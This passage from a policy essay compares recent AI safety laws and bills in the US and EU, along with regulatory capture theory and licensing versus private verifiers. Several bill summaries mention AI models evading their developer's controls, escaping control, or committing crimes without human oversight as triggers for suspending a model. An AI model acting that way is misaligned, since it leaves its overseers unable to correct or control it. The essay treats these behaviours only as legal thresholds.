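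New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. New York has already opened registration, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

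All three laws rely on information asymmetry as a justification, and disclosure suits that problem. But because developers write their own frameworks, the laws reward vague promises. Suppose one developer promises to hold back any model that scores above 20% on a virology test, and another promises only to "consider" doing so. If both release models that score 30%, only the first has broken its promise. An auditor who checks whether developers kept their promises would pass the second.

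The fines are too small to change this. At Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion, a $1 million fine is about eight minutes' income. Much depends on how officials implement these laws. Ziosi argues in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026. Every provider has to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of free open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

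The Act puts heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, has such risk. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or about $2 billion for Anthropic, and can order the provider to restrict or recall a model.

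The documentation duties rest on information asymmetry, and the testing and security duties rest on harm to outsiders and catastrophic risk. These justifications fit fairly well, but they don't fit the definition of systemic risk, which includes negative effects on fundamental rights and on "society as a whole". A power to recall models is easy to defend when the risk is biological weapons, but much harder to defend when it covers anything officials think is bad for society.

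### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would turn the leading state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national ones, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Fines would reach $1 million a day. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also override, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

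Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement that this would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws.

Overriding state laws needs its own justification, and the best is that a state can impose costs on developers and customers elsewhere who can't vote there. But this argument is weak against these three reporting rules, because a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.

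In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It has three tiers, and each adds to the duties of the one before:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; pay for a yearly compliance audit |
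| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed private verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The verifiers deal with information asymmetry better than the state laws do. They assess whether a developer's safeguards are adequate as well as whether the developer follows them. They see unredacted records and send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time. Under this bill, the regulator could read the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's public assessment and review whether the public version hid too much.

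The standard that verifiers would apply is harder to defend. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $10 billion in benefits a year and could cause a $2 trillion disaster. It passes if the yearly chance of disaster is 0.1%, which makes the expected harm $2 billion, but fails if the chance is 1%, which makes it $20 billion. No existing test can distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite verdicts.

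The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines catastrophic as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

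This threshold suits a reporting duty better than a power to stop releases. Anthropic could pay $1 billion out of a week's revenue, so a court could make it compensate the owners of damaged property. The particular argument for acting in advance concerns deaths and losses that nobody could pay for. The definition also leaves out fraud that takes small sums from millions of people, even though this is a clear externality.

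The bill became H.R. 9925 and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). The July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revised version does not override stronger state laws.

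### The other federal proposals

**The SAFE AI Act.** Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of this bill on the same day as Trahan's revision, and a discussion draft soon afterwards. According to a press release from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would include safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". States could adopt stronger rules. The bill's provisions and justifications resemble those of the FRONTIER Act.

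Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the strictest proposal. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime in which advanced models need approval before release, and say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Only catastrophic risk could justify such a rule, since the other justifications support milder measures.

**The Senate negotiators' draft.** John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. According to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the government could also block certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws. The negotiators had published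 no text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

A duty of care is a good way to address harm to third parties. But like negligence law, it depends on knowing what proper care is, so for frontier AI it would mean little until a regulator or the courts defined that standard.

**Anthropic's draft.** In October Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers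 could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill would require officials to prove to a court that a model is dangerous before blocking it. Safety advocates were furious, and Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

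**The AI Risk Evaluation Act.** Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal testing programme in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, so that Congress could base later rules on test results. Congress would receive a recommendation for permanent oversight within 360 days, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that fears superintelligent AI. The options include licensing, a new agency and even nationalisation. Collecting evidence before choosing how to regulate is sensible, though a year may be too short to develop the tests.

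| Law or bill | Main instrument | Justification | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Published frameworks, incident reports | Information asymmetry | Good, but vague promises are safest for the company |
| SB 315 | The same, plus yearly audits | Information asymmetry | Better |
| EU AI Act | Documentation, testing, security, recall | Information, outside harm, catastrophe | Good, except that "systemic risk" is too broad |
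| June draft | Frameworks, audits, override of state laws | Information asymmetry | Good, except for the override |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Licensed verifiers, emergency orders | Information, catastrophe | Good on information; the test for safety is unworkable |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Frameworks, outside checks, emergency orders | Information, catastrophe | Good in outline |
| Senate draft | Duty of care, power to block | Outside harm, catastrophe | Depends on the meaning of "unsafe" |
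| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Catastrophe | Poor for models that add no new danger |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, block through a court | Information, catastrophe | Narrow, and perhaps too slow in an emergency |

### Justifications that these laws do not use

None of the four enacted laws rests on scarcity or natural monopoly. SB 53 comes closest to scarcity, because it also started the planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others who can't afford enough computing power. CalCompute is a subsidy and gives California no control over private chips. The EU Act touches on market position, since the Commission may consider a model's reach when deciding whether it poses systemic risk. The Act presumes a high impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. But the resulting duties concern safety, and none limits prices.

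The public-utility and neutrality rules that Sitaraman, Ramzanali and their colleagues favour are the proposals that would rely on market power. None of the federal safety bills depends on those rules. An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing. It would have used chips as a checkpoint, so its justification didn't depend on shortages either.

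### Stigler's theory of capture

A licensing agency would not necessarily reduce the catastrophic risk that might justify creating it. George Stigler explained in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) why an industry might welcome its regulator. The state can forbid others to compete, which no company can do. Companies will offer campaign money and votes in exchange, and politicians need both. He listed four things industries ask for: subsidies, limits on new entrants, restrictions on substitutes, and fixed prices.

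His best-known example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a new major airline start since its creation in 1938. He also compared states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s. States with many farm trucks tended to allow heavier trucks. States where railways mostly carried goods over short distances, and so competed directly with trucks, tended to set lower limits.

The public often loses these contests because each person has little at stake. Suppose a rule gives three companies an extra $500 million a year each and costs 100 million customers $20 each. Customers lose $2 billion and the companies gain $1.5 billion, so the rule is wasteful. But each company can afford many lobbyists, and hardly any customer will spend an afternoon fighting over $20.

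Capture theory explains less than it seems to. Congress abolished the airline board's control over routes and fares in 1978, although most airlines wanted to keep it. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, argued in 1976 that politicians balance an industry's support against its customers' support, so no group gets everything it wants. Capture is therefore a risk to check for in each rule, and an industry's support for a rule does not prove capture.

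### Are AI companies seeking rules that shut out rivals?

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In 2026 critics on the left joined in. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to oppose regulation but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies have proposed solutions. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders.

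Safety rules could most plausibly protect large companies from competition through fixed compliance costs. Suppose audits, filings and lawyers cost $20 million a year. That is 0.03% of revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion a year and 20% for one that takes in $100 million. The July FRONTIER Act would exempt the smaller company from the audits unless it had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. If it had, $20 million would be at most 6% of its average yearly AI spending. That is a real burden, but it would be unlikely to keep out a well-funded competitor.

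The companies' lobbying also doesn't fit very well with the charge that they want safety laws as protection from competitors. A political fund with more than $100 million, whose backers include OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act when he ran for Congress. If large developers saw safety laws mainly as protection, they would have wanted him to win. Many of the people asking for stricter rules have nothing to sell. Bruce Yandle, an economist, called alliances between people who profit from a rule and people who support it on moral grounds "bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups that gained when American towns banned Sunday alcohol sales. The fact that some supporters profit from a rule does not show that the others are wrong to want it.

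There is better evidence that companies want weak national rules in place of stronger state ones. Public Citizen, a consumer group, said Big Tech was "celebrating" the June draft, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws, and it required less of evaluators than the FRONTIER Act did. This is capture too, but it harms the public through accidents rather than high prices. Anthropic may have proposed a modest bill because it thought one could pass. Whatever its motive, lawmakers should not let the regulated companies write the definitions.

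### Who would gain from a licence?

An approval requirement would give large developers a stronger advantage than an audit does, because it can delay a competitor's release. Suppose a leading company, whose staff know the agency well, gets approval in two months. A newcomer finishes an equally good model three months after the leader and waits eight months for approval. Its model reaches customers nine months after the leader's instead of three. The leader can also keep selling its previous model, which the agency has already approved, while it waits for approval of the new one.

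The advantage would still be smaller than in broadcasting, because an AI agency could approve every safe model, whereas the FCC had to choose between applicants for the same frequency. Congress could reduce the advantage further by setting a deadline for each decision and forbidding the agency to consider whether the market needs another developer.

Foreign developers of open-weight models could also gain. American customers tired of waiting for an agency to approve new models can download unapproved Chinese ones instead. Longer waits would lead more customers to do this, and the agency would know least about the models they chose.

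Officials also have a personal reason to be slow. An official who approves a model that later causes a disaster may lose her career. If she instead holds back a useful model for six months, she will hear complaints mainly from its developer, because the people it would have helped don't know what they missed. In the earlier example of a test that flags 59 models out of 1,000, 50 of the flagged models are safe. An agency that must justify each halt has to investigate those 50 quickly, whereas a licensing agency can leave them in the queue.

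### Could a licence become control over what models say?

Broadcasters' experience suggests that a licensing requirement could lead AI developers to act on officials' hints. A developer that needs approval for a new model every few months would have reason to do so far more often than a station renewing its licence.

Officials already care what chatbots say. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. The same month, Missouri's attorney general demanded explanations from four technology companies because their chatbots had ranked Trump poorly on antisemitism. These officials could use only the government's purchasing power and consumer law. An agency that could refuse to approve a model's release could have made a much stronger threat.

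A government could also use licensing against a developer in a dispute that isn't about speech. In early 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A licensing agency under the same President could have delayed Anthropic's next model and cited safety as the reason.

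The First Amendment might not give developers much protection. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as speech. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Even a developer that would win in court might rather change a few answers than wait a year for a ruling.

The July FRONTIER Act covers help with weapons, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful oversight, and escape from control. A chatbot's political opinions fall under none of these, but a standard such as "unsafe" or "in the public interest" would give officials room to object to those opinions.

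### How would a licence end?

Radio licensing lasted long after its original justification had weakened, partly because stations and politicians both benefited from it. AI licensing could also lose its justification if defences improved so much that a model's help with a virus or a cyberattack no longer mattered, if researchers found a reliable way to show that models are safe, or if a dangerous ability became so widely available that holding back one more model achieved nothing.

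The July FRONTIER Act handles the last case badly. It excludes information that people can easily find elsewhere, unless the other source is also a foundation model. Officials might therefore restrict an American model for giving information that anyone could get by downloading a Chinese model.

An expiry date forces Congress to revisit a law, but legislators can renew it hastily, without thinking it through, to avoid blame for letting it lapse. Expiry dates do sometimes work. Part of the Patriot Act, which had let the government collect telephone records in bulk, lapsed in March 2020 after Congress failed to agree on a renewal. An expiry date would work better for AI if the agency had to publish, well in advance, how many models it had stopped, how many of those turned out to be dangerous, and what losses the delays had caused.

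### Competing private overseers

Dean Ball proposes private certifiers, voluntary for developers, as an alternative to a single agency. The idea draws on a 2019 proposal by the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, to have private regulators compete for clients under government supervision.

This arrangement addresses part of the worry about broadcasting. If one overseer is slow or takes political hints, a developer can go to another, so no single official can delay a model. Private bodies could also pay engineers more than the civil service does and revise their tests without waiting for a new regulation.

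The FRONTIER Act's verifiers are a compulsory version of the same idea. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate — and a bipartisan solution*, a supporter argues that the government should not just run the tests itself, because good tests do not exist yet and a market for verification would attract money and talent to develop them. According to the article, the strongest independent work now comes from a few small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate.

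Competition can also reward leniency, as it did among credit rating agencies. Suppose a verifier could win another client worth $20 million a year by being less strict, but would lose a licence worth $200 million if the government caught it. Leniency would be profitable unless the chance of getting caught was above 10% a year. Disasters are far too rare to expose leniency that often, so the government has to check the verifiers' work directly.

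Under the FRONTIER Act, the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could order a fresh assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, much like the spot checks that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful. But developers would still choose their verifiers, whereas the Gujarat experiment did not let firms choose their auditors. The bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe they failed to foresee. Perhaps nobody would take the job without that protection, since no verifier could pay for a $2 trillion disaster, but it leaves a careless verifier with little to lose except its licence.

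Ball's version has two further weaknesses. Joining is voluntary, so the most reckless developers may stay out. Developers who do join are protected from lawsuits, which removes one of the few incentives to prevent everyday misuse. The FRONTIER Act avoids both problems by making verification compulsory for the largest developers and giving the immunity to the verifiers instead.

Neither version removes political influence entirely, because an official still decides who may be a verifier. When a verifier's licence is up for review, the official could influence a developer by hinting to the verifier, just as surely as by hinting to the developer directly.

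*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a more public system, in which federal agencies set hazard levels, as they do for nuclear facilities, and dedicated examiners work inside the companies. These examiners would learn more than an outside auditor, and developers could not choose a lenient examiner. But examiners might grow sympathetic to the staff they work with or want a job at the company, so they would need to rotate regularly.

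### Which safeguards the bills contain

The July FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both let officials stop a model only for specified dangers, but the FRONTIER Act defines its trigger loosely. An "imminent catastrophic risk" is a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. An official could argue that any model with such a risk presents it now, even if no disaster is close. Congress could fix this by requiring evidence either that the harm itself is likely to happen soon or that waiting would make it impossible to prevent. The second condition is needed for open weights, because a developer can publish them long before anyone misuses them.

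In the June draft, only the override of state laws would have expired, after three years. The July FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, but orders issued under it do. A provisional order to suspend a model lapses after at most 45 days. A final order lapses after 90 days, though the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding each time. These limits protect a developer from a ban that stays in force only because officials forgot about it, but they don't make Congress reconsider the power to issue these orders.

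**Court review.** Under the July text, a developer cannot challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaces it, unless it claims that the Act is unconstitutional. It can ask for a hearing, but the Secretary who issued the order also decides the outcome. The best open-weight model is 93 days behind the leaders, so a leading developer would lose about half its lead in 45 days, before a judge looked at the evidence. A court could then overturn the final order only if it was unlawful or arbitrary.

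Anthropic's draft has the opposite fault, because officials would need to persuade a court before acting. A better rule would combine the FRONTIER Act's short provisional order with the burden of proof in Anthropic's draft. Officials could stop a model immediately for a few weeks, but would then have to convince a judge to extend the order. The reported Senate draft also provides for a challenge in federal court, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process.

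**Exemptions for small developers.** The state laws, the June draft and the FRONTIER Act all reserve their heavier duties for large companies, which makes the rules less likely to protect incumbents. But the FRONTIER Act's tiers depend on revenue as well as spending, so a company that spends $3 billion on research and sells nothing would not have to publish a framework or have an auditor. Its model could be as dangerous as any other company's, and it would be less able to pay for the damage. Spending alone would be a better test. The regulator can raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though training is becoming more efficient and dangerous models may soon need less computing power.

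**Limits on informal pressure.** The July FRONTIER Act makes its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Broadcasting never had such a rule. The rule would not have helped in the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, because officials gave a reason other than catastrophic risk. It could also do harm if the orders proved too slow, which is close to Hashim's complaint about Anthropic's bill.

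**Rules for the government's own models.** The same Act excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so officials could stop a company from selling a model to the public while their own agencies used an equally dangerous one. Congress could require an independent verifier with a security clearance to assess military models while keeping their details secret.

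**Money and staff.** An agency that cannot afford its own experts has to believe what companies tell it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the July bill gave the new Under Secretary no budget or special hiring authority, and allowed fees only to cover the cost of the register. Fees on the very large developers could fund the whole office at little cost to them, provided that Congress set the amount and the agency could not earn more by being lenient.
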